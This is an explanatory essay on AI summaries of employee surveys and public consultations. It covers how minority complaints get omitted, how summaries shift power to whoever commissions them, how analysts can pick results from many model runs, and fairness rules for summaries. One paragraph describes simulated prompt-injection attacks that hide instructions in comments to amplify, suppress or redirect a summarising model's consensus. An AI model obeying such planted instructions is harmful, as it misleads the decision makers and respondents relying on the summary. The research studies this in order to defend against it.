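Balanced sampling could make comments about the pump much more likely to be included. If the topic "equipment" contained 100 comments, 30 of them about the pump, a random selection of ten would include three pump comments on average. A random ten from the whole survey would most likely include none. But the method depends on the topic labels, as Energage acknowledges. It also removes information about prevalence, because a topic with 30 comments may supply as many to the sample as one with 300. Energage says that even niche topics are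 represented, but it gives no test results for its own product.

Perceptyx's *AI Can Summarize Employee Feedback* (2026) announced the results of a test of the underlying models in July. PYX Labs, a research group that the vendor funds, gave seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI 84 tasks based on employee feedback. Psychologists and other specialists in workplace behaviour had set the criteria for a good answer. The models scored between 76% and 82% on tasks with clear numerical answers, but between 14% and 57% on synthesis, which means combining scattered remarks into one interpretation.

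CXM's *AI Handles Simple People Data Well*, a trade press article about the test, explains that the synthesis tasks asked for a specific recommendation that managers could act on. Models lost marks for generic advice such as "improve communication", for repeating the data and for suggesting something impractical. A summary could fail on those grounds and still report every complaint accurately, so the low scores don't mean that up to 86% of the summaries were wrong.

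The published results also include no score for human analysts, so they can't show whether people would do better. Perceptyx has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells employee-survey services and its research group offers to help AI developers improve their models. For minority positions, a more useful result is that each model overclaimed about twice across the 84 tasks. Joseph Freed, who heads PYX Labs, warns that such errors can lead managers to act on the reactions of "a vocal few". That mistake gives a minority position too much weight instead of losing it, and a board would need to know how many people a claim is based on to catch either problem.

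No published independent test appears to measure how often these products omit a rare complaint. A hospital considering such a product could test it by adding a few realistic complaints to an old survey and checking whether the summary includes them.

### AI in the middle manager's place

A language model has some advantages over a middle manager as a channel for complaints. A manager may soften a complaint to protect their career, to spare a friend who bought the pump, or to avoid the embarrassment of delivering bad news. A model doesn't have these motives. It also treats comments from the nurse whom everyone finds difficult the same as her colleagues' comments, at least if her name isn't on them. If most upward distortion comes from motives like these, sending the model's summary directly to the board could be a big improvement.

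But the software often adds a level instead of replacing one. In Culture Amp's example, the administrator copies the summary into a message for a manager and into a presentation for senior leaders. The administrator and the manager both have careers to protect, and either could drop the sentence about the pump. The leaders might trust the result more because they believe it came from a neutral machine.

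Managers can also follow up a complaint, which a summary can't do. A ward manager can look at the pump, ask the nurse what happened, and raise the problem again at the next meeting if nobody acts. She can often deal with it herself, and if she replaces the pump the same afternoon, the board may not need to know. In the company that Reitzig and Maciejovsky studied, managers judged 35% of the relevant ideas to be useful only locally, so an idea that isn't passed up isn't always lost.

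The ward manager can also vouch for the person who complained. In the earlier example, the equipment manager put the chance of a fault at 10%, and an inspection was worthwhile if that chance was above 12.5%. Suppose an anonymous comment says the pump has stopped twice, and such a comment is 1.2 times as likely when the pump is faulty as when it works. The chance of a fault rises only to about 12%, so the equipment manager does nothing. Now suppose the ward manager says the comment came from a careful nurse who rarely complains, and a comment from such a nurse is five times as likely when the pump is faulty as when it works. The chance rises to about 36%, and an inspection is clearly worthwhile. An anonymous survey protects the nurse, but it also prevents anyone from vouching for her.

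Using AI instead of managers to summarise staff concerns would therefore help most with problems that managers have reason to hide, such as their own bullying, and least with technical warnings whose importance depends on who is speaking. This is a guess based on how the two channels work, since no study seems to have compared them on the same complaints.

It is also unclear whether staff write less freely when they know AI will read their comments. Research on other kinds of communication is mixed. In *Straight Talk*, a 1999 laboratory experiment by Sussman and Sproull, 117 people gave good or bad news to someone they believed was a student. Those who gave bad news by email were more thorough and distorted it less, according to Dibble's 2017 paper. In Dibble's own experiment, however, people were about equally reluctant whether a friend asked in person, by text or by email. The friend had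 chosen the channel, which may explain the difference. Both studies involved messages to a person, so neither tested the effect of an AI reader.

In a 2014 study by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people talked about their health and feelings to a character on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to reveal things than those who believed a person did. But a health interview differs from a report to an employer. In experiments published in 2024 by Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek, people felt less autonomy and complained more when AI monitored them than when a person did. A nurse who sees summarising software as a private listener may tell it more than she would tell her manager, while one who sees it as surveillance may write nothing.

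The people who opted out of AI summarising in Greater Cambridge evidently objected to it, but nobody knows whether the rest held anything back. An employer could test this with a split ballot, telling a random half of staff that AI will summarise their comments and the other half that a colleague will, and keeping both promises. The comparison would have to include how many people in each half answered and how many raised a problem, since the most worried may write nothing.

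What an organisation does after a survey may matter more than who reads it. Reitzig and Maciejovsky's participants held back mainly because they felt powerless. If nurses hold back for the same reason, they won't be much more willing to report faults to an AI that can't punish them, but they might be if the hospital repairs a pump they have already reported.

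## How summaries shift power towards whoever commissions them

The hospital's personnel department commissioned the staff survey. It wrote the questions and chose the list of themes, and it will still have all 1,000 comments after the board has read the one-page summary. This gives the department influence over what the hospital does, even if everyone in the department is honest. It can leave a point out of the summary, it knows things the board doesn't, it can rerun the analysis until it likes the result, and it can read comments that the staff can't. Commissioners had most of these advantages before language models existed, but AI strengthens some and can weaken others.

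### Points that nobody has to answer

In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in an American city by looking at who got their way when the city made important decisions. In their reply a year later, "Two Faces of Power", Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that Dahl had overlooked the power to keep an issue from coming up for decision at all. In a retrospective on the article, Stone (2006) describes their view as a third way between the elitists, who thought a small group ran American cities, and pluralists such as Dahl, who thought many groups shared power.

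Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, then sits through it in silence. He may be afraid of seeming disloyal, or he may think nobody else agrees with him. Either way, the policy's defenders get to keep it without having to argue for it or win a vote.

Leaving a point out of a summary can benefit whoever would have had to answer for it, even if the omission was an accident. Suppose nurses report that an infusion pump needs repair. If the summary mentions the pump, the board has to pay for the repair or decide not to, and the nurses can appeal against a refusal recorded in the minutes. If the summary omits it, the board makes no decision, so the nurses have nothing to appeal against.

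Critics such as the political scientist Raymond Wolfinger objected that researchers can't observe a decision nobody made. A consultation that publishes its responses partly solves this problem, because anyone can compare them with the summary. Outsiders who did this found that Canada's official summary had left out some of the main worries about educational technology.

A short summary has to omit most points, so a single omission is weak evidence that the commissioner has gained power. To show that commissioners gain, researchers would have to find that summaries omit points the commissioner dislikes more often than equally common points it likes. Most published tests of AI summaries instead compare majority opinions with minority ones, and a minority opinion may suit the commissioner.

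### Who decides in practice

The hospital's board has the right to decide which equipment to replace, but it can make little use of that right if it knows only what is in a one-page summary. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). Real authority depends on who has the information.

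In their model, a principal (here the board) and an agent (the personnel department) each try to find out which of several projects is worthwhile. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. A principal who has found out chooses for itself. One who hasn't found out approves whatever an informed agent recommends, because picking a project blindly could be disastrous. The agent therefore makes the real decision with probability

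(1 − E) × e

Suppose the board understands 10% of issues and the department, working by hand, understands 50%. In practice, the department decides the issues that it understands and the board doesn't, which is 45% of the total. If a language model lets the department understand 90% of issues, its share rises to 81%, although the board's formal authority hasn't changed.

The board also has less reason to check. Let B be the benefit to the board of a good project, and α the chance that the project the department prefers also suits the board. Before the cost of its own effort, the board can expect

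B × [E + (1 − E) × e × α]

so each extra unit of E is worth B × (1 − e × α). If α is 0.8, that value falls from 0.6B to 0.28B when e rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The more the department knows, the less the board gains from opening the comments itself. If it stops opening them, it loses still more control.

The board can still benefit when it loses control. In this example its expected benefit rises from 0.46B to about 0.75B, because the department usually recommends something that suits the board and previously made no recommendation half the time. In the model, a bad recommendation is no worse for the board than doing nothing. That assumption may hold for a new noticeboard, but it doesn't hold for closing the wrong ward.

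Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority. A minister with 100,000 responses and a deadline faces both. A decision maker could recover some control by querying the comments directly. Under the same formula, if the board understood 60% of the issues this way, the department would decide only 36% of all the issues, even with its own language model.

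Nobody seems to have tested this theory on AI summaries, but it fits the European company whose middle managers screened staff ideas. Although senior managers had the formal authority, an idea went no further if a middle manager judged it useless.

### Running the analysis until the result suits

A department that pays consultants up to £100,000 to analyse a consultation will rarely order a second analysis to see if it likes the result better. With a language model, it can run 20 in a day. Suppose 48% of the hospital's comments support a new rota, and different prompts and models give estimates that vary around that figure with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Each analysis might be defensible on its own, but the highest of 20 estimates will average nearly 52%, so the personnel department could report that most comments support the rota.

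Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much an analyst can change the results through this kind of choice in *Large Language Model Hacking*. The term "hacking" is modelled on "p-hacking", in which researchers try different statistical tests until one gives a significant result.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets. One task was to decide whether sentences from British party manifestos were left-wing or right-wing on economics. The right answers came from human labels or, in some tasks, from known facts. The researchers then had 18 language models label the same texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

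Next, they tested 2,361 hypotheses on both sets of labels, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the models' labels showed a statistically significant difference that the correct labels didn't, failed to show one that the correct labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

| Error | Average rate for GPT-4o | Possible with at least one version, all 18 models | Possible with at least one version, seven best models |
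|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference that the correct labels don't show | 26% | 94% | 70% |
| Missing a difference that they do show | 32% | 98% | 68% |

With all 18 models to choose from, an analyst could also reverse 68% of the real differences. Honest analysts who picked one version and stuck to it would still often go wrong. The combined rate of the three errors was about 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for labels assigned at random.

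The 94% figure partly reflects the number of attempts. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90 versions. If each had an independent 5% chance of producing a false difference, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did. Real versions aren't independent, because they label the same texts, but the calculation shows why having many versions to choose from is dangerous even when each is fairly good.

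Some of the errors are trivial, because researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and changing a few labels can move a result across that threshold. Error rates were highest near the threshold, at close to 70%. But the models also made mistakes about large differences, even when their labels were accurate. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

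The results apply most directly to claims that compare groups, such as "nurses worry about equipment more than doctors do", and many consultation reports make few such claims. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. The study shows that an analyst could choose a convenient result, but it doesn't show that governments or employers do.

A reader can't tell from a finished report whether its author ran one analysis or 20. Baumann and colleagues recommend that analysts register their models and prompts in advance and report every version they tried. They also found that using 100 human labels alone produced false differences only about 10% of the time. A sceptical board could ask someone to label 100 comments by hand before believing a surprising comparison.

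### What staff can't find out about one another

Thirty nurses have reported the pump. The personnel department knows about all 30 reports, but each nurse may know only about their own. Suppose each nurse would refuse to use the pump if they knew that five colleagues had had the same trouble. The 30 reports would be more than enough to make them all refuse, but nurses who know only about their own report will keep using the pump, like the silent professor who thinks he is alone.

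Unequal access to staff comments mattered less when they sat unread in an archive, because the department didn't know much about them either. Now it can ask a language model which wards are angriest or which objections to a new rota are most common, and prepare its replies before a meeting. A staff representative has only what colleagues have mentioned. The department may have a good reason to keep the comments private, since they can identify the people who wrote them, but that reason doesn't apply to a count, such as 30 objections to the rota.

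Some evidence suggests that people feel less alone when they can see what others have said. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested VoicesView, an AI tool that presents public comments made to a city council. Before using it, 49% of the 72 participants agreed that commenters raise issues they themselves care about, and afterwards 62% did. The change in the average rating could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The share who believed that commenters can influence the council rose only from 49% to 51%, which is unsurprising because the tool doesn't show how the council voted.

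Showing people the opinions of others can also put pressure on a minority. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, had 144 people read simulated online discussions. Readers moved further towards the majority when the page showed what percentage of commenters agreed than when they read the comments alone. Telling staff that 90% of their colleagues like the new rota could discourage the rest from objecting, although telling them that 30 colleagues have reported the pump could encourage another to speak up.

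Some tools let participants see the analysis. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to?* (2026), a post by a British consultation specialist, describes the Dutch software Dembrane, which transcribes small-group conversations and picks out themes while people are still in the room. Participants can then challenge the result and learn what the other groups said.

### The older argument about polls

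Critics of opinion polls made a similar argument about power long before AI. In 1948 the sociologist Herbert Blumer objected that polls count everyone's answer equally, whereas officials must deal with organised groups that differ in influence and determination. Officials want to know who is behind an opinion and how hard those people will push for it. Blumer accepted that polls work for elections, where every vote counts the same, but he thought they missed how opinion affects most other decisions.

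Counting themes has the same weakness. A count of 30 doesn't show whether the nurses are ready to stop work over the pump, but a delegation of nurses would make that clear to the board.

The political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg argued in *The Captive Public* (1986) that polls help governments, which can learn about discontent before it becomes disruptive and then adjust their policies or just their publicity. Before polls, people who wanted the government to know their opinion usually had to do something, such as organise a petition, a march or a strike. They chose the subject and the moment, and the effort showed that they cared. Polls replaced this with individual answers to questions that someone else had chosen.

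He also thought polls weakened the leaders of organised groups. Officials who had once relied on union leaders to tell them what workers wanted could commission a poll instead. His argument is about governments and public opinion, so it doesn't show that a staff survey weakens a hospital's union. A union could equally use the results to support its case, if the employer shared them.

This criticism only partly applies to comments in people's own words. A nurse asked about rotas can write about the pump, which she couldn't do in a tick-box poll. But the employer still chooses when to ask, and the theme list determines whether her answer is categorised as anything more specific than "other".

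*The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), by the pollster George Gallup and Saul Rae, offers an answer to such critics by presenting polls as a way for ordinary people to be heard over lobbyists and party bosses. Organised pressure is expensive, and the groups that can afford it aren't always the ones with the best case. Polls therefore probably help ordinary people when they replace lobbyists, but may not when they replace people's own elected representatives.

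### How summaries change readers' minds

The commissioner's influence also depends on how much a summary affects its reader. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this on 278 American adults, who imagined buying a camera, a dog lead, a changing table and bin bags for a friend. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers had rewritten real Amazon summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative.

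The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when they saw it before the reviews and about 0.4 points when they saw it afterwards. The reviews had much the same effect whether people saw them first or second. Negative summaries moved attitudes more than positive ones. When a summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

Many participants didn't notice the summary's effect. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases. Telling a board to be sceptical of AI might do little good, because these participants were already sceptical and the summary influenced them anyway.

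This is mildly encouraging for the hospital, since even four comments might correct a misleading page. But participants had to read the reviews, while a busy board member can skip the comments. The summaries were also more one-sided than most real ones, whose milder distortion might have a smaller effect or be harder to notice.

AI summaries can also shift political opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Both kinds of summary shifted attitudes towards the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms also changed support for related policies by nearly as much, while those that stressed benefits had no clear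 effect on policy support. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle increased its effect on attitudes, but not on policy support.

The comparison pages had no summary, so a paragraph written by a person might have had the same effect. This hardly matters for the commissioner's power, because the commissioner controls the page whether a person or an AI drafts it.

PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports an experiment in which 1,912 people read short AI summaries of two historical events, and the summaries shifted their opinions. The researchers tested both the slant that models acquire in training and the slant that comes from instructing the model to write a liberal or conservative version. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports a smaller test with 70 people,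 in which readers of AI summaries said they would buy a product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for readers of the original reviews.

Balanced wording can also mislead. In the experiment by Govers and colleagues, prose summaries made polarised discussions seem more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. A board that read such a summary of staff views on the rota might conclude that the staff had no strong feelings and keep the existing rota, which would suit anyone who preferred it.

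None of these experiments tested officials or managers making decisions at work. They might be harder to sway, since they know the subject and have to defend their decisions. In the study by Xu and colleagues, summaries that stressed benefits had less effect on people who knew the topic well, but summaries that stressed harms did not show this pattern for attitudes. However, officials have less time to read than the paid volunteers did, which might make them easier to sway.

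### The case against AI in formal decisions

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, by the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), argues that governments should keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. It considers projects that use models to summarise what citizens say, write statements many people could accept, predict how individuals would vote, or guide discussions.

Lazar and Manuali's main argument starts from the claim that citizens with opposed interests can live together partly because those who lose can see why they lost. Anyone can understand a majority vote, and the losers can ask for a recount. A summary of public opinion also tends to help one side. If nobody can inspect or repeat the process that produced it, the other side has a ready reason to reject the summary and any decision based on it. A procedure for settling disputes should therefore be fair, simple, secure,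 transparent and open to challenge. Lazar and Manuali think language models don't meet these conditions and may never do so.

They also worry that a minister can question or dismiss an official who misreports a consultation, but can't hold a model responsible. Different officials make different mistakes, which may cancel out, whereas one model used across government can repeat the same mistake everywhere. This would give some influence to the model's developer, whom neither the public nor the department chose. In a 2026 study by Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues, reported by the Oxford Internet Institute, models that edited people's social media posts on disputed topics changed the direction of the message, even when told to keep its meaning. If citizens use such a model to polish their responses and officials use it to summarise them, its slant could enter twice.

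Some researchers have gone further and trained models to predict a person's opinion on policies that the person has never seen, so that software could vote on the person's behalf. Lazar and Manuali argue that even perfect predictions would be a loss, because people wouldn't take part in politics themselves or have the chance to change their minds after meeting someone who disagrees.

They also doubt statements that models write to win wide support. In one project, 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally well. A vague statement can get such ratings by hiding disagreement, and people might look harder for differences if their own money or rights were at stake.

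The argument is strongest against predicted votes and generated agreements, because these would replace the citizens' own decision. It is weaker against summaries of consultations, because a consultation isn't a vote and the minister remains responsible for what the government does next. When officials write the summary themselves, the losing side can't get a recount either, and human errors won't cancel out if everyone involved has the same reason to play down bad news.

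The form of the summary also matters, because a critic can redo the counts in a published table of themes but not in a page of prose. Lazar and Manuali do not object in principle to AI summaries of consultations, and think models could make them much more useful once there are clear standards for what a good summary contains. They cite evidence from 2024 and earlier that models handled long texts poorly and missed rare but important points. Models have improved since then, but tests of models from 2025 still found that summaries represented unusual opinions less well than others.

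In the meantime, they would rather use language models outside government, to help citizens find information, translate or simplify official language, and discuss politics with one another. This would give the tools to the people officials are supposed to answer to.

### The case that AI spreads power

Supporters of AI summaries can argue that consultation already gives some people more of a hearing than others. Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told the US Congress that only one in seven eligible citizens had contacted their representative in the past year. He attributes most of the silence to frustration rather than contentment. Those who take part are often better organised or more directly affected than others. Consultation Guru mentions complaints that a small group of nearby residents dominates many planning consultations, and that some ministries have become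 too close to particular industries.

A department that can't read 100,000 responses will still meet trade associations. If a language model can process every response, people without a lobbyist have a better chance of affecting the result. The 2024 paper *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* makes this case. It points out that models had already produced balanced summaries of the views of small groups, and suggests that newer ones could do so for thousands of people or more.

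AI also makes it easier to check the commissioner's work. Within about three months of Canada publishing its summary and responses, a law professor, a news site and a researcher had each produced their own analysis. All three had flaws, but other people could find them because the material was public. A hospital union with access to anonymised comments could produce its own analysis in an afternoon. It could also expose LLM hacking by using the same method, running many analyses and comparing the results. If the personnel department reports that 52% of comments support the rota, but 19 of the union's 20 analyses put the figure below half, the department should explain the difference.

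Leaders, too, can bypass people who have a reason to mislead them. In her essay for Reboot Democracy, Noveck points out that frontline workers learn every day where public services are failing, but this knowledge often stays in one part of the organisation. A board that can search the comments directly doesn't depend on managers to pass that knowledge on.

These are real advantages, and even an imperfect summary is an improvement for someone whose comment nobody would otherwise have read. But a board that uses summaries to bypass its managers can bypass union representatives in the same way. Both are intermediaries with interests of their own, but staff choose their representatives, who can come back next month and ask why nothing has happened. A summary can replace the information representatives bring to the board, but not the pressure they put on it to act.

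Processing every response still leaves out the people who didn't respond. As Consultation Guru puts it, better analysis of an unrepresentative group "is still an analysis of an unrepresentative group". If lobbyists use AI to write more submissions, processing them all could even increase the lobbyists' influence.

### When each side is right

Both arguments can be right about different summaries. The table sets out what would have to be true for each.

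| Advantage | The commissioner gains if | Other people gain if |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving points out | Readers see only the finished page | Outsiders can compare the page with the responses, and the decision maker has to answer what they find |
| Knowing more than the decision maker | Only the commissioner can query the responses | The decision maker can query them too and has time to do it |
| Choosing among analyses | The commissioner picks a version after seeing the results | The commissioner fixes the method in advance, or others can rerun it |
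| Seeing all the responses | Respondents see only their own | Respondents can see at least how many others agree with them |

Canada's consultation came fairly close to the last column because the ministry published the responses, though not its prompts. In Britain's vaping consultation, officials refused to release the responses, so outsiders couldn't have checked the themes however cheap the software was. Staff surveys usually belong in the middle column, partly for good reasons of confidentiality, and cheaper AI analysis doesn't help a union that doesn't have the comments.

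Whether staff can rely on a summary also depends on what its commissioner wants. The personnel department has no reason to hide a faulty pump, so the nurses and the department both gain if its software finds the 30 comments and the board reads about them. If the comments were instead about how the department handles bullying complaints, staff would be relying on the department to report on itself. They would do better if someone else commissioned the summary.

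## Ways to keep minority positions and make summaries checkable

Staff can rarely choose who commissions a summary, but they can ask for rules about what it must include and for ways to check it. One page can't hold everything, so any rule has to specify whose views get priority. The simplest way is to rank views by how many people hold them.

### A guaranteed place on the page

Voting theorists judge elected committees by a rule called justified representation, which also works for lists of statements. Suppose n people respond and the summary has room for k statements, or one for every n/k people. If at least n/k people all support the same possible statement, the rule requires the summary to include a statement that at least one of them supports.

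Suppose a page summarises the opinions of 100 nurses in five statements, so a group needs 20 members to have a claim to one. Sixty nurses complain about rotas, 22 about the infusion pump and 18 about parking, and each supports only statements on their own subject. Five statements about rotas would break the rule, because the 22 nurses who complained about the pump would have no statement they support. Replacing one rota statement with a pump statement fixes this. The 18 nurses who complained about parking have no claim, however serious their problem is.

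The rule can leave most of the statements on the page unconstrained. One statement on rotas and one on the pump are enough to satisfy it, so the other three could all be about parking. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) makes the same point about a list of seven opinions, where two very popular ones may satisfy the rule and leave the other five unconstrained.

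Justified representation also applies to people rather than to the points they raise. Suppose three of the 22 nurses who reported the pump also support one of the rota statements. Those three count as represented, which leaves only 19 unrepresented, so the page can omit the pump even though 22 nurses reported it. This would happen often in a staff survey, since many people have more than one complaint.

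The threshold is the main problem for the hospital's survey of 1,000 staff. With five statements, a group needs 200 members to be entitled to one, and only 30 people reported the pump. The page would need 34 statements before the rule entitled those 30 people to one.

### Statements that a model writes to fit the rule

Unlike a committee election, which has a fixed list of candidates, a summary could contain any sentence. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to search the possible sentences. They also tighten the rule so that each statement represents an equal share of the respondents. In the example of the 100 nurses, one rota statement can then represent only 20 of the 60 who complained about rotas, so the page needs three statements on rotas. It also needs one on the pump, which leaves the fifth place free.

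To choose five statements for 100 people, the method first looks for a statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible. It adds that statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people who would like it most, and repeats the search with the other 80. A model predicts the ratings from each person's survey answers, so nobody rates the new statements during this process.

Fish and colleagues tested those predictions on statements that people had already rated and found an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. The model they used, GPT-4o, was poor at working out which 20 people could agree on something, so other software grouped similar people and GPT-4o wrote a statement for each group.

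In August 2024 they used the method to summarise the views of 100 Americans on abortion in five statements, then asked a fresh sample of 100 to rate the statements. They assigned 20 people to each statement in whatever way gave the highest average rating. 84 of the 100 gave their assigned statement one of the top two ratings, compared with 78 for a list that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt. Most of the good result therefore came from having five statements and a capable model, and a smaller part came from the method.

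In the trial, five people in the second sample gave the top rating to a statement on the other list calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases, and a lower rating to the statement assigned to them. The rule did not require a statement for these five because they were well below the threshold of 20.

The guarantee assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly, which it doesn't. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues therefore suggest having participants vote on the finished list and on one another's statements. The organisers would reject the list if a large enough group preferred a participant's statement. This lets people's real votes override the model's predictions, but it requires participants to come back for a second round.

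### Shorter statements for smaller groups

Allowing a fixed number of statements works badly for small groups, because a group gets either a whole statement or nothing. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, divide up words instead. If n people share a page with room for B words, a statement of c words needs the support of at least c × n/B people.

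This helps the hospital a great deal. On a 300-word page, a nine-word statement needs 9 × 1,000/300 = 30 supporters. "Thirty staff say an infusion pump keeps stopping mid-treatment" has nine words, so it would have just enough supporters, provided that none of the people who reported the pump already counted as represented by another statement.

The word limit also prevents a kind of false balance. Boehmer and colleagues imagine nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would give everyone something to support but could badly mislead a reader about how many people hold each opinion. Their rule gives the nine people nine tenths of the page, though, as with other proportional summaries, filling that space may mean repeating the majority's points.

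The researchers tested their system on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 comments about improving Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6, its statements scored between 3.4 and 3.9 on average, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for four simpler methods. But GPT-4o gave these scores, and nobody asked the people who wrote the reviews to rate the statements. Each run took between 31 and 65 minutes. Newer models are faster, but a consultation with 100,000 responses is more than a thousand times larger than these tests.

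### An audit of summary questions

The same rule can test an existing list. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) applies it to deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss a policy and ask experts questions. Participants propose far more questions than the experts have time to answer, so a moderator picks a few.

The researchers examined 12 sessions, each with between 48 and 293 people. For each list of questions, they looked for the largest neglected group, meaning one in which every member is closer to some unused question than any member is to anything on the list. A list of k questions for n people fails if this group has at least n/k members. The session in the last column had 164 people and eight questions, so its list would fail if a neglected group had at least 21 members.

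| How the list came about | Sessions failed, out of 12 | Largest neglected group in one session of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator's choice | 6 | 26 |
| Random choice (average) | 12 | 25 |
| GPT-4o (average of 100 lists) | 3 | 19 |
| GPT-4o (best of 100 lists) | 0 | 11 |
| Best selection of participants' own questions | 0 | 5 |

De and colleagues write that the AI lists consistently did better than the moderators', but in their own figures the average AI list scored worse than the moderator's in two of the 12 sessions. The best AI lists did very well, but the researchers picked them using the same score they then reported. The moderators didn't know about the score and may have wanted something else, such as questions the experts could answer.

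The last row may be the most useful for a commissioner. In the four largest sessions, the best selection of people's own questions beat the best of the 100 AI lists. People can also recognise their own words, which makes the result easier to trust. But finding the best selection can take too long for a live event.

The audit assumes that participants support a question if its embedding is close to that of the question they proposed. Nobody asked them which questions they supported. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, this measure ranked a true duplicate above a non-duplicate about 87% of the time. That is good enough to compare methods across many sessions, but the measure could easily be wrong about a particular group, because questions for and against a policy may use nearly the same words.

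A related method can identify comments that a summary underrepresents. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes a test on a summary of 75 comments from Bowling Green. The software gives each comment a notional budget, and a low budget suggests underrepresentation. Comments about improving traffic flow had low budgets, and they were largely missing from the summary. An analyst could use a list of low-budget comments to decide what to reread, without trusting the exact numbers.

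### Opinion groups from real votes

Polis, an online platform that governments in Taiwan, Australia and elsewhere have used, avoids most of this guesswork by asking participants to submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the few directions in which people's votes differ most. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, explains that the software repeats this calculation as votes arrive, starting from the previous result. People who vote alike appear close together on a map, and the software divides them into opinion groups. Its report highlights statements typical of each group and statements that all the groups support.

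At the hospital, the votes would show how many people have had trouble with the pump, not just how many wrote about it. If one nurse submitted "The infusion pump on my ward keeps stopping", hundreds of colleagues could each confirm or deny it in a few seconds.

But Polis doesn't guarantee that a small group will appear separately on the map. It groups people by the biggest differences in how they vote, so 30 people who disagree with everyone else on one statement will probably be placed in a larger group. Votes also leave out the reasons and conditions that people would give in a longer comment, and a statement submitted late may get few votes.

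Language models could fill some of these gaps. According to Fish and colleagues, Christopher Small and others proposed several uses for them in Polis in 2023, including summarising the discussion, moderating statements and predicting how people would vote on statements they haven't seen. Predicting votes is the riskiest of these for minorities, because real votes are evidence that a group exists, while predicted votes may only reflect the model's generalisations about people of that sort.

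A model that reads comments is also open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a comment. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* simulates such attacks with data from a British experiment in 2023. The simulated attacks tried to amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the consensus, and their success depended on how evenly opinion was split and on the rhetoric used. Polis without a language model is not open to prompt injection because it only counts votes, so attackers would have to cast fake votes instead.

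### A draft that participants can criticise

Respondents can also read a draft and object to it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this with AI, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system tested, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, used Chinchilla, a model that was already old by then.

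Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a paragraph. One model drafted many possible group statements, another predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. The participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, and the participants voted again.

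Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. To check whether people simply like whatever they see after making an effort, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the new statements did not reflect the criticisms. Participants preferred the ones that reflected them.

To measure the weight given to dissent, the researchers used embeddings to place each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. They calculated how far the group statement lay from the majority's average position towards the minority's. On average, minorities made up 29% of a group. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones.

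This is the most direct evidence that a round of criticism helps a minority, but the measure covers only the direction of an opinion. For example, a statement can move towards the opponents of a new rota without mentioning one opponent's worry about rushed handovers. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) also points out that the result is an average across the experiments. It doesn't guarantee that any particular minority will be heard.

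Participants became somewhat more likely to agree with the majority, even though the text gave more weight to dissent. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Participants may have heard good arguments, but a decision maker who wants to know what they thought before the discussion should keep their first answers.

The well-known comparison with human mediators showed only a modest advantage for the machine. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were not professionals, and they got no round of criticism. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more or less likely to include the minority's view.

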